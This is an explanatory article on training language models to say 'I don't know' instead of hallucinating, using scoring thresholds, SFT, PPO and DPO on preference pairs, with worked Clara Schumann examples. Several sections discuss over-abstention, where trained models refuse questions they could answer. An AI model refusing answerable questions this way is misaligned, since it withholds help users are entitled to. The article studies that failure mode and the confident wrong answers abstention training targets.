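# Training language models to prefer abstaining over hallucinating, with PPO and DPO on preference pairs

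## What is the model being trained to do?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It will usually answer a factual question even when its training hasn't equipped it to answer correctly. Researchers call a factually wrong answer given as if it were true a hallucination. One remedy is to train the model to abstain, which means saying something like "I don't know" when it lacks the knowledge to answer. Since 2024, several research groups have tried to do this by training models on pairs of responses, one marked better than the other, so that they learn to favour the better kind. The usual training algorithms are proximal policy optimization (PPO) and direct preference optimization (DPO). The first experiments used Llama 2, a family of models from Meta.

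When asked what year the pianist Clara Schumann died, a model can give the correct year, 1896, say "I don't know", or give a wrong year, such as 1887, as confidently as it would give the right one. For someone who can't check the answer, the correct year is the most helpful response and the wrong year is the most harmful, because it may end up in a concert programme, while "I don't know" only sends the person to an encyclopaedia. Reliable behaviour therefore requires ranking a correct answer above an abstention and an abstention above a wrong answer. OpenAI has published the same ranking as guidance for its own models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, call that guidance vague because it doesn't assign numerical values to the three outcomes.

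The ranking is hard to train because the right choice depends on what the particular model knows. A model that produces 1896 nearly every time should give that answer, while a smaller model whose attempts scatter across the 1880s and 1890s should say "I don't know." No single list of questions on which to abstain would work for all models, because each has its own knowledge boundary, the line between the questions it answers correctly often enough and those it does not. Finding that line is the first step in training.

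A model may decline to answer for reasons other than lack of knowledge. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as any refusal to answer and traces refusals to the query (nobody could answer it), the model's knowledge, or human values (answering would do harm). For example, a model that declines to explain how to build a weapon may know how to build one. The preference pairs discussed here concern the model's knowledge.

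### When answering pays

Suppose a grader gives c points for a correct answer, a for an abstention and w for a wrong answer, with c larger than w. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect pc + (1 − p)w points from answering and exactly a points from abstaining. Answering pays when the first quantity exceeds the second, which rearranges to

p > (a − w) / (c − w).

With scores of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, the right-hand side is 0, so any chance of being right justifies a guess. With scores of 1, 0 and −1 it is 1/2, so the model should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. With 1, 0 and −3 it is 3/4. A model with a 60% chance of getting Clara Schumann's year right would average 0.6 points by answering under the first scheme, 0.2 under the second and −0.6 under the third. Abstaining always scores 0, so the model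 should answer under the first two schemes and abstain under the third, even though its knowledge is the same in all three.

Only the position of a between w and c matters here. Kalai and colleagues give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a reward t for abstaining, and the formula then returns t itself as the threshold. Their version with an error penalty of L points has the threshold L/(1 + L), so a penalty of 3 and an abstention reward of 0.75 create the same incentive. (The 2025 preprint of this work prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold. That is a slip, since its own formula gives 3.)

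Ranking a correct answer (c) above abstaining (a), and abstaining above a wrong answer (w), does not determine how confident the model should be before it answers. Any scores in that order put the threshold somewhere between 0 and 1, so a model that answers whenever it has a 5% chance of being right and a model that requires a 95% chance can both be following the ranking. The right threshold depends on how harmful an error would be, and a made-up load limit for a lift is more harmful than a made-up acronym. Preference pairs contain only the order, not the scores, so whoever builds them has to set the threshold another way, usually by deciding how often the model must get a question right before the question counts as known.

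### Why a model guesses by default

The habit begins in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a large body of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this stage would produce errors even if every sentence in the text were true. They start from a simpler task, sorting statements into valid and invalid, on an even mix of true statements from the training text and random false ones. Any language model can do this sorting, because it assigns a probability to every statement: count a statement as valid if its probability exceeds one divided by the number of possible errors. They then prove that

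error rate when generating ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − (valid statements / erroneous statements) − δ,

where δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text. For birthdays the subtracted ratio is tiny, since each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. Pretraining also tends to make δ small, because a model with a large mismatch could lower its training loss just by rescaling its probabilities. That leaves the sorting error. If a birthday never appeared in the text, no pattern separates the true date from the false ones, so the sorter fails and the generator must err as well.

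In a simplified setting where facts follow no pattern, the bound implies that a pretrained model's hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, we should expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. The bound still holds if the training text includes "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

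This theorem covers pretrained models whose probabilities match their training text. It does not make hallucination inevitable for every system. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that never hallucinates because it answers only from a table of stored answers and a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". Later training could in principle move a model toward that behaviour. They argue that models still guess because the field gives them one point for a correct answer and zero for either a wrong answer or an abstention. Under such grading the threshold for answering is zero, and abstaining is never the best response. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades chat responses on a ten-point scale, and its rubric may score an abstention below a fair response that contains some hallucination.

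The 2026 *Nature* article by Kalai and colleagues adds an experiment that tested a simple safeguard on four leading 2025 models, using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did not, the system abstained. The safeguard reduced both wrong answers and accuracy for all four models. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but its score with one point deducted per error rose from 0.05 to 0.28. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the safeguard helped under every rule tested. With stated penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than abstaining on every question.

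So a developer who reports accuracy loses by adopting a safeguard that works. The experiment trained no models, so it does not test whether leaderboards are why hallucination persists. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *TruthRL*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and tested it on CRAG, a question-answering benchmark, without access to documents. Before training, the model got 40.1% of the questions right and 44.5% wrong, and abstained on the remaining 15% or so. After training on reference answers, it got 28.9% right and 71.1% wrong. After reinforcement learning that scored an abstention as badly as an error, it got 42.8% right and 57.2% wrong. Both pairs of figures add up to 100, so the abstentions had vanished, as the threshold formula predicts when a equals w.

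Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *Incentives or Ontology?* that hallucination is built into the transformer, the network design behind current language models, rather than caused by training incentives. They say a transformer stores statistical associations between pieces of text but has no representation of what it knows, so when it learns to produce "I don't know", that response is another text pattern unconnected to actual ignorance. They conclude that only an outside check can help, and they report perfect abstention precision for their Licensing Oracle, which tests each claim against a structured store of facts.

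That result shows that a checker that already has the facts can catch errors, but it doesn't rule out training a model to do so. It matters little that an abstention is a text pattern, as long as the model produces it for the right questions. To do that, the model needs some usable signal of whether its answer is likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work that found such signals in models' internal activations. Ackermann and Emanuilov would describe these signals as traces of how densely the training text covered a topic. They may be right, but such traces could still be enough to train on. The success of preference training depends on how well they work, which has to be tested experimentally.

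A middle position looks the easiest to defend. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) holds that basic limits guarantee some hallucination, and that benchmarks and reward models then amplify it by penalizing abstention. The pretraining theorem is consistent with the first claim, and the CRAG figures are consistent with the second. There is also a commercial objection. In *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds*, Tangermann reports the view of Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, that AI companies have no economic incentive to fix the problem. This objection concerns whether anyone will deploy models that abstain, not whether such models can be trained.

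A model can also answer wrongly when it has the knowledge it needs. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, plus one fact that ruled out one of them. Across 2,925 questions and eight model configurations, the models picked the wrong scientist between 2.5% and 37.2% of the time when they had to respond with only a name. In many of these cases, the same model answered correctly when asked about the deciding fact by itself. Training a model to abstain on such questions would prevent the wrong answer but also hide knowledge that the model has and fails to apply.

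### The training methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example responses. To teach abstention this way, one collects questions that the model gets wrong and trains it to respond to them with "I don't know". This works, but Wen and colleagues report that Cheng and colleagues (2024) and Brahman and colleagues (2024) both found that SFT can make models more conservative, so that they wrongly refuse more questions.

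A preference pair consists of a question and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. If the model knows when Clara Schumann died, the chosen response is "1896" and the rejected one is "I don't know". If it doesn't know, the chosen response is "I don't know" and the rejected one is a wrong answer such as "1887". Unlike an SFT example, the pair also shows the model a response to avoid.

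A reward model is a separate network trained on preference pairs to score responses, giving higher scores to the kind of response that people or rules have marked as chosen. It can also score responses that were not in any of those pairs.

Schulman and colleagues introduced PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, in 2017. The language model samples responses to questions, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes the high-scoring ones more probable in small steps. In this kind of training, a penalty keeps the model close to the reference model, a frozen copy of its starting state. Liang and colleagues (2024) used a reward model and PPO in this way to train abstention.

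DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no separate reward model. It trains on a fixed set of pairs, raising the probability of each chosen response relative to the rejected one, with the reference model as the baseline. Cheng and colleagues and Brahman and colleagues both used DPO to counter the excessive caution that SFT had produced.

People often call DPO reinforcement learning because it is derived from the same goal that PPO pursues in this setting, high reward without straying far from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues showed mathematically that a model can be trained toward this goal by fitting the preference pairs directly. In practice, DPO looks much more like supervised learning, because the model doesn't try out responses during training and learn from the results. PPO does sample responses, so it can penalize wrong answers that the model starts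 giving during training, whereas DPO works only with the responses in its data.

Neither PPO nor DPO guarantees a good balance between answering and abstaining. Wen and colleagues warn that preference training can make a model abstain too often if the preference data favour abstention.

### How to measure success

Evaluating the model requires several metrics, because it can improve on one by getting worse on another. Accuracy is the share of all questions the model answers correctly. Precision on attempted questions is the share of its answers that are correct, excluding abstentions. The hallucination rate is the share of all questions it answers wrongly.

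Over-abstention means abstaining on a question the model would have answered correctly, and its rate is the share of those questions on which the model abstains. The truthful rate is the share of all questions on which the model either answers correctly or abstains when it would not have answered correctly. Correct minus wrong is accuracy minus the hallucination rate. Wei and colleagues use it as their default measure and call it truthfulness, which is easy to confuse with the truthful rate.

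Suppose a model answers every question on a 100-question test and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. After abstention training, it answers 50 of those 60 correctly and abstains on the other 10. Of the 40 it got wrong before, it abstains on 25 and still gets 15 wrong. Its precision is then 50 out of 65 attempted answers, its over-abstention rate is 10 out of 60, and its truthful rate is 75 out of 100 (the 50 correct answers plus the 25 abstentions on questions it didn't know). The table compares this model with the same model before abstention training and with one that abstains on everything.

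| Measure | Always answers | After training | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct / abstained / wrong | 60 / 0 / 40 | 50 / 35 / 15 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% | 0% |
| Precision on attempted questions | 60% | 77% | undefined |
| Hallucination rate | 40% | 15% | 0% |
| Over-abstention | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| Truthful rate | 60% | 75% | 40% |
| Correct minus wrong | 20 points | 35 points | 0 points |

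Training lowered this model's accuracy by 10 points, so a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put it below the untrained model. Its precision rose, but precision is easy to inflate, since a model that answered one question correctly and abstained on 99 would score 100%. Correct minus wrong is harder to inflate, though it scores correct answers 1, abstentions 0 and errors −1, which builds in the 50% threshold for answering. If each error instead loses three points, the trained model scores 5, the model that always answers scores −60, and the model that always abstains scores 0.

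Measuring over-abstention and the truthful rate requires knowing what the model would have answered if it had tried. Researchers estimate this by sampling responses. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each training question and labelled the question unknown only if all 256 were wrong. A stricter standard for "known" would reclassify some questions as unknown and change both figures, even if the model stayed the same.

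The truthful rate also depends on the difficulty of the test. The model that always abstains scores 40% here because 40 of the questions are beyond its knowledge. If 80 were, it would score 80%. Its hallucination rate is zero on any test, but it is useless because it answers none of the 60 questions it could have answered.

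## How are the preference pairs made?

Researchers first question the model they intend to train, then use its answers to decide which response to mark as chosen. In the simplest setting, the model answers from memory, without documents or a search engine.

Suppose a model answers three questions about Clara Schumann ten times each. When asked whom she married, it correctly says Robert Schumann every time. When asked what year she died, it gives the correct year, 1896, six times and a different wrong year each of the other four times. When asked which city her grave is in, it says Frankfurt, where she died, eight times and Leipzig, where she was born, twice. The correct answer is Bonn. A method for making preference pairs has to turn these thirty responses into training data.

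### Labelling questions by sampling

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, used Llama-2-7b-chat, the smallest of Meta's Llama 2 chat models. They took questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset that lists accepted answers for each question. They sampled ten responses to every question, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. A program marked a response correct if it contained an accepted answer. This check is crude, since it would accept "either 1896 or 1887" if only one of those years was right, but in earlier tests on part of TriviaQA it agreed with human graders about 90% of the time.

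The share of correct responses served as a measure of the model's confidence. A question counted as known if this share reached the knowledge threshold, and as unknown otherwise. The main experiments used a threshold of 1.0, so one wrong response out of ten made a question unknown. By that standard, about 45% of the TriviaQA test questions counted as known for Llama-2-7b-chat.

Cheng and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on half of the labelled questions, using its own correct answers as examples for known questions and an abstention for unknown ones. They then built the pairs from the fine-tuned model's responses to the other half. For known questions, they ranked a correct answer above the abstention, and for unknown questions, they ranked the abstention above a wrong answer. The fine-tuned model already abstains on some unknown questions, so an unknown question can yield a pair only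 if the model still answers it wrongly.

When the researchers instead used labels from two other models of similar size, Llama abstained much more often on questions it could have answered.

### The abstention template

Cheng and colleagues used a single abstention template throughout. It states that the question is "beyond the scope of my knowledge" and that the model is "not sure what the answer is". The fixed wording makes abstentions easy to count, because a program can search for it, but the search misses abstentions that are worded differently. The DPO-trained model sometimes reworded the template on a test of questions about invented entities, where abstaining is always right, so the researchers had to search for a shorter phrase from the template instead.

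Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, allowed more varied wording. If their model had produced no abstention of its own, they drew one at random from 50 that ChatGPT had written. The examples they print apologize for limited computational ability and recommend a calculator, which suits the arithmetic problems in their training data but not a question about a composer's grave. They detected abstentions with another language model, which extracted the answer from each response if there was one, so detection did not depend on set wording.

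### A rule with three cases

Xu and colleagues also sampled several responses to each question from a Llama 2 chat model, but they sorted the questions into three groups:

- If every response was correct, the pair ranked a correct answer above an abstention.
- If some were correct and some wrong, it ranked a correct answer above a wrong one.
- If none was correct, it ranked an abstention above a wrong answer.

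This rule requires an answer key. A calculator can supply one for arithmetic, but many questions that people ask have no prepared answer. Xu and colleagues therefore wrote a second rule based on agreement among the responses. It counts how often the most common answer occurs and compares the count with half the number of samples, rounded up. With ten samples, six or more matching answers produce a pair that ranks answering above abstaining, and four or fewer produce the opposite pair, while exactly five fits neither case. The researchers applied this rule to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, without using its solutions.

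The idea is that a model asked the same question repeatedly will give the same answer if it has learned it and different answers if it is guessing. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, which is consistent with guessing.

### The three questions under each rule

The table applies these rules to the questions about Clara Schumann. Each cell gives the chosen response first and the rejected one second.

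| Rule | Husband (10 of 10 correct) | Year of death (6 of 10) | Grave (0 of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known or unknown, threshold 1.0 | Robert Schumann / abstention | abstention / wrong year | abstention / Frankfurt |
| Known or unknown, threshold 0.5 | Robert Schumann / abstention | 1896 / abstention | abstention / Frankfurt |
| Three cases | Robert Schumann / abstention | 1896 / wrong year | abstention / Frankfurt |
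| Agreement | Robert Schumann / abstention | one of the ten years given / abstention | Frankfurt or Leipzig / abstention |

With an answer key, the recipes differ only on the year of death. At a threshold of 1.0, training pushes the model to abstain on a question it usually gets right, and 1896 doesn't appear in the pair. At 0.5, training pushes the model to answer, and the four wrong years aren't used. The three-case rule uses both right and wrong answers, which may help the model settle on the right date. But its pair contains no abstention, so it doesn't directly train the model on whether to answer, and the model has to generalize from questions it got entirely right or entirely wrong. The rule would also produce the same kind of pair for a question the model got right once in ten attempts as for one it got right nine times.

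The three-case rule makes good use of partial knowledge, since a model that outputs 1896 six times out of ten evidently has some information about the date. The rule is weaker as training for abstention because it leaves out the questions where it is hardest to decide between answering and abstaining. A fixed threshold decides those cases, but the result depends on how well the threshold is chosen.

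The agreement rule gives a worse result for the grave. Eight of the ten responses are "Frankfurt", above the cut-off of five, so the rule treats the question as one the model can answer. The chosen response is drawn at random from the model's answers, in this case Frankfurt or Leipzig, and the rejected response is the abstention. Training on that pair makes the model more likely to state a falsehood and less likely to say "I don't know". If the model had guessed ten different cities, the rule would have correctly made the abstention the chosen response. The rule therefore reinforces errors that the model makes consistently, as it might with a popular misconception.

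The random draw also has a 40% chance of making a response with the wrong year of death the chosen response, even though six responses agree on the right year. Drawing only from those six would fix this, but it wouldn't help with the grave. Xu and colleagues report that the pairs they made without an answer key were noisier.

Nor does a finer measure of agreement solve the problem. Abstention methods in general, according to *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025), split questions either by checking the answers or by measuring the model's uncertainty. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (2024) takes the second approach. It groups sampled answers by meaning and calculates

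entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Below a chosen cut-off, the training example is the model's usual answer, and above it an abstention. The method uses SFT, but the same split could be used to build pairs. For the three questions, the entropy is 0 for the husband, 0.50 for the grave and 1.23 for the year of death. Any cut-off that lets the model answer the question about the year, which it usually gets right, also lets it answer the question about the grave, which it always gets wrong.

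### What the threshold decides

With an error penalty of L points, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the model's confidence is above L/(1 + L), so a knowledge threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of 1 point and a threshold of 0.9 to a penalty of 9. Cheng and colleagues use a threshold of 1.0 in their main experiments, which corresponds to no finite penalty. Taken literally, this threshold means that no number of correct answers could make up for a single error. In practice, the standard is somewhat looser because each question is tested with only ten samples, and a question that the model gets right 95% of the time has a 60% chance of passing with ten correct responses.

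Cheng and colleagues tested thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0, using SFT rather than preference pairs. As the threshold rose, a larger share of training questions was labelled unknown, and the trained model gave fewer correct answers but abstained correctly more often. Its truthful rate, which here counts abstentions on questions labelled unknown as truthful, also rose. They conclude that raising the threshold makes the model more truthful but less helpful.

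The first half of that conclusion depends partly on how they measure truthfulness. At a threshold of 1.0, a question that the model gets right nine times out of ten is labeled "unknown". Answering it counts as truthful about 90% of the time, whereas abstaining always does. Abstaining therefore scores higher than answering on every question the model gets right only some of the time, including many where a person would be better off with the answer. The fall in correct answers is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on the labels.

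Their DPO results are less clear-cut. Standard DPO gave a truthful rate of 74.3% at a threshold of 0.5 and 66.1% at 1.0, the reverse of the SFT pattern. Adding a small SFT term to the training objective changed the rates to 72.4% and 77.9%. They explain that without this term, the model at 1.0 sometimes failed to reproduce the abstention template accurately. Their program detected abstentions by searching for the template, so some of the gap may have come from abstentions it missed.

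A developer can also let the user choose the threshold. Cheng and colleagues combined the datasets from all ten thresholds and put a confidence level in front of each question, from 0.1 for the strictest threshold to 1.0 for the loosest. The question about Clara Schumann's death would then have the answer 1896 at the six thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6 and the abstention template at the other four. They trained on these examples with SFT, so the method doesn't use preference pairs. The confidence level is useful only if the model has learned what it means and hasn't just memorized ten separate cases. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) tests this in a reinforcement learning experiment with two confidence thresholds that the models hadn't seen in training.

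A model can have a threshold even if nobody has stated one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, abstained half the time when its confidence was about 77%, which corresponds to a penalty of a little over 3 points per error. A single threshold describes the model's behaviour only roughly, because each additional 10 percentage points of confidence lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12 percentage points.

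### Pairs based on confidence or a listener

Some recent methods use the model's confidence to construct the responses themselves. *Direct Confidence Alignment* (2025) applies DPO to models that answer multiple-choice questions and state a probability of being right. It compares the stated probability with the one the model internally assigns to its answer. The chosen response is a version of the answer modified using the internal probability, and the rejected response is the original. The aim is to make the model's stated confidence match its internal confidence. But like the agreement rule, this method doesn't check the correct answer, so a model that internally assigned 90% to Frankfurt would learn to say "90%".

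Internal confidence may also be unreliable. *CATTO* (2026) says models are often badly calibrated after preference training, including DPO, meaning that their confidence doesn't match how often they are right. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that DPO made calibration worse in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, while SFT produced well-calibrated confidence. Its TriviaQA pairs always ranked an answer above an empty response, whether or not the model knew the answer. That is nearly the opposite of an abstention recipe, so abstention pairs may not have the same effect. Still, most chat models have already been through preference training, so anyone who builds pairs from their probabilities should first check those probabilities against the models' actual accuracy.

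*Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) also uses a model's internal beliefs to build fine-tuning data intended to reduce both over-abstention and hallucination.

In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) started from how an answer affects the person who receives it. They had Mistral-7B, a small open model, write ten responses to each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions and express its confidence in words. They told a second copy of the model to play a listener, pretend to know nothing about the world, and accept or reject each answer by its phrasing. Before the listener saw a response, a program removed the answer from the text, because the listener otherwise tended to accept answers it would have given.

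Stengel-Eskin and colleagues ranked responses by whether they were correct and whether the listener accepted them. Correct answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected tied for first. Correct answers that it rejected came next, and wrong answers that it accepted came last. Comparing responses to the same question produced 13,785 preference pairs for DPO.

This method ranks a confident answer above a hesitant one if the answer is right, such as "Robert Schumann" for Clara Schumann's husband, and below it if the answer is wrong, such as "Frankfurt" for her burial place. It can also rank a wrong answer above a right one. If the listener rejects both a hesitant "1887" and a hesitant "1896" for the year she died, the method favours "1887", because only the first rejection was correct. This ranking makes sense if the goal is for listeners to judge answers correctly.

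None of the training responses was an abstention, yet the share of test questions that Mistral-7B gave no identifiable answer to rose from under 1% to 25%, typically because it said it didn't know. This is probably because the pairs rewarded hesitation about wrong answers, and the model learned to hesitate so much that it sometimes gave no answer. The abstentions were fairly selective, since the untrained model got 33% of those questions right, compared with 62% of the questions that the trained model still answered. Still, the model over-abstained substantially, because it could previously answer a third of the questions it abstained on.

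In a human study, five annotators judged answers to questions they couldn't answer themselves. They accepted 32 wrong answers from the untrained model and 17 from the trained one, but almost the same number of correct answers from each (31 and 30). Five people are too few to establish how the public would respond, but the result suggests that the training did more than exploit quirks of the simulated listener.

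Other researchers have since used simulated listeners to build pairs for different purposes. *Direct Preference Optimization for Adaptive Concept-based Explanations* (2025) builds them for explanations of a classifier's predictions and updates the listener during training. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) builds them for games in which a model describes images.

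For abstention, the main difficulty is choosing a listener. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) points out that matching a model's confidence to its accuracy is often not enough to understand the risk that people will rely on it too much. This is a good reason to include the listener's reaction. But people interpret the same words differently. A single simulated listener ignores this variation, so a phrase that it rejects as hesitant may still persuade some readers. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) represents a phrase such as "probably" by a range of probabilities that readers might plausibly take it to mean, but its method rewrites finished answers and builds no preference pairs.

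### What a ranking leaves out

Training on the pairs doesn't supply the scores that a ranking lacks. To fit a reward model, Cheng and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both minimize

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

where r is the score that the reward model gives a response and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the gap between the two scores grows, but nothing in it specifies how large the gap should be. The size of the gap after training depends on such things as how consistently one kind of response wins in the data and how long training continues. It doesn't depend on how much harm an error would do.

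A ranking of outcomes discards how much better one is than another, as the scoring in Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' human study illustrates. Annotators gained 1 point for accepting a correct answer or rejecting a wrong one, lost 1 for accepting a wrong answer and lost half a point for rejecting a correct one. If an answer has probability p of being correct, accepting it earns 2p − 1 points on average and rejecting it earns 1 − 1.5p, so accepting is better when p exceeds 4/7, or about 57%. (Annotators were told to reject anything less than 50% likely to be right, which doesn't quite match the scores.) If they lost 3 points for accepting a wrong answer instead, the break-even probability would rise to about 73%, but the preference pairs would be the same because the four outcomes would still be in the same order.

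Xu and colleagues do put a weight on errors, but only when they evaluate the trained model. Their reliability score is

α × truthfulness + (1 − α) × accuracy,

where truthfulness is the share of responses that are not wrong and α represents how much the user minds errors. A correct answer contributes 1 to this score, an abstention α and a wrong answer 0, so answering pays when the model's chance of being right exceeds α. A user with α = 0.9 should want a far more cautious model than one with α = 0.3. The pairs are the same for both, because α plays no part in making them.

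Researchers can select pairs based on how much the two responses differ in score. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) picks the two responses to a question that differ most in factual precision, and requires a difference of more than 0.1. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) builds 21 preference datasets that differ in where the chosen and rejected responses fall in the range of reward scores, and trains a model on each. Once the pairs are selected, standard DPO uses only which response was chosen and ignores the size of the difference.

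For abstention pairs, developers could account for how serious errors are more directly by varying the knowledge threshold. They could require ten correct responses out of ten for questions about drug doses and only five for questions about composers. This would leave the pairs unchanged for questions that the model always or never gets right. If the model gave six correct responses, the chosen response would become the abstention for a drug question but remain the answer for a composer question.

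## How does PPO learn abstention from a reward model?

PPO needs a score for every response the model produces during training. Researchers get these scores from a reward model, which they train on the preference pairs and then freeze.

### From pairs to scores

A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs one number instead of a next word. Its training loss, written out with the question included, is

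loss = −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)),

where x is the question, y₊ the chosen response, y₋ the rejected one, r the score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). One can read σ of the gap as the probability, according to the reward model, that the chosen response wins. If both responses score the same, that probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response leads by 2 points, the probability is 88% and the loss 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore changes the reward model most where it ranks a pair the wrong way round.

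The reward model's loss depends only on the differences between the scores of responses to the same question. Adding five points to the score of every response to a question about Clara Schumann's grave would leave the loss unchanged. "I don't know" can therefore score −3 on one question and 4 on another, and each score is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of the answers to that question.

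The pairs also leave out some comparisons. In the running example, the model never gave the correct answer, "Bonn", so its pair ranks the abstention above "Frankfurt", and no pair compares the abstention with "Bonn". The reward model therefore extrapolates its score for "Bonn" on this question from other questions.

### From scores to behaviour

The language model in training is called the policy. PPO adjusts it to maximize the average of

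r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

over training questions x and responses y that the policy samples. Here π(y|x) is the probability of response y under the policy, π_ref(y|x) is its probability under the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is zero when policy and reference model agree.

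For each sampled response, PPO estimates an advantage, which is how much better or worse the response did than the policy's expected result on that question. A second network usually estimates the expected result. PPO makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. It also limits each update by removing the incentive to push a response's probability further once it has moved outside a narrow range around its previous value.

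Suppose the policy abstains in one of ten attempts at the question about the grave, and the reward model gives the scores below. The numbers are invented. We use the average score, −0.84, as the expected result. The penalty is still zero because the policy hasn't changed yet.

| Response | Times sampled | Score | Advantage | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Frankfurt" | 7 | −1.0 | −0.16 | less probable |
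| "Leipzig" | 2 | −1.2 | −0.36 | less probable |
| "I don't know" | 1 | 1.0 | +1.84 | more probable |

One update moves these probabilities only slightly. The policy then samples again, and as abstentions become more common, the average score rises, so each abstention has a smaller advantage. The penalty also grows. If training reached the optimum, each response's probability would be its reference probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Abstention on this question would rise from 10% to 46% with β = 1, to 87% with β = 0.5, and to almost 100% with β = 0.1. Doubling all the scores would have the same effect as halving β. How likely the trained model is to abstain therefore depends partly on β and the scale of the scores.

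This update can't reinforce "Bonn" because it isn't in the table. It also couldn't reinforce "I don't know" if the policy never produced it. Researchers therefore start PPO from a model that already abstains sometimes. Cheng and colleagues first fine-tuned their model on abstentions, then started both PPO and the reward model from it. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), Kang, Wallace and colleagues started their TriviaQA runs from a model trained to output "I don't know" 40% of the time.

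### What the reward model has to judge

A grader with an answer key could mark "Frankfurt" wrong, and the policy would learn over many attempts that abstaining gets a higher reward. A reward model has no answer key when it scores new responses. Xu and colleagues started both the reward model and the policy from Llama 2-Chat 7B, so a fact missing from one is probably missing from the other. A reward model that lacks the fact about Bonn can't identify "Frankfurt" as false. It can still estimate whether the policy has the fact, by learning that the policy's attempts at obscure questions of this kind tend to lose to abstentions.

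Training on preference pairs built from a larger model's answers would reward a smaller policy for attempting questions that only the larger model can answer. Xu and colleagues point out that most public preference data mix responses from several models, so they can't be used to determine what any one model does and doesn't know.

Kang and colleagues tested how reward models score answers to questions beyond their knowledge. They trained two versions of Llama 2 7B to predict 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. In both, half the training answers to familiar questions were correct. The training answers to unfamiliar questions were all correct in the first version and all incorrect in the second. On unfamiliar test questions, the first version gave high scores whether or not the answers were true, and the second gave low scores. So when a reward model can't tell whether an answer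 is correct, its score moves toward the typical score for unfamiliar examples in its training data. In abstention pairs, an answer to an unknown question always ranks below abstaining, which is the tendency the reward model should learn.

### Why generic preference data fall short

Xu and colleagues first trained a reward model on several public preference datasets that rank responses for overall helpfulness, then continued its training on abstention pairs. They tested each version on new response pairs. For known questions, a correct answer should outscore an abstention, and for unknown questions, an abstention should outscore a wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of pairs each version ranked correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

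| Training data | Arithmetic, known | Arithmetic, unknown | GSM8K, known | GSM8K, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic pairs only | 73.9 | 49.9 | 95.0 | 27.3 |
| Generic + GSM8K abstention pairs | 60.7 | 41.5 | 42.9 | 56.3 |
| Generic + arithmetic abstention pairs | 90.3 | 83.0 | 91.6 | 41.6 |
| Generic + both | 88.4 | 84.7 | 70.6 | 64.9 |

When trained on generic data alone, the reward model did no better than chance on unknown arithmetic questions. It scored the wrong answer above the abstention almost three quarters of the time on unknown GSM8K problems. PPO with such a reward model would train the policy to guess rather than abstain.

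Adding both kinds of abstention pairs raised the two figures to 84.7% and 64.9%, but much of the change on GSM8K was a general shift toward abstention. Accuracy on known GSM8K problems fell from 95.0% to 70.6%, so the improved reward model ranked an abstention above a correct answer in 29% of those pairs. With known and unknown problems weighted equally, accuracy rose only from 61% to 68% on GSM8K, compared with 62% to 87% on arithmetic. The GSM8K pairs were the noisy ones, labelled by agreement among the model's answers, and adding only these pairs made the reward model worse at arithmetic.

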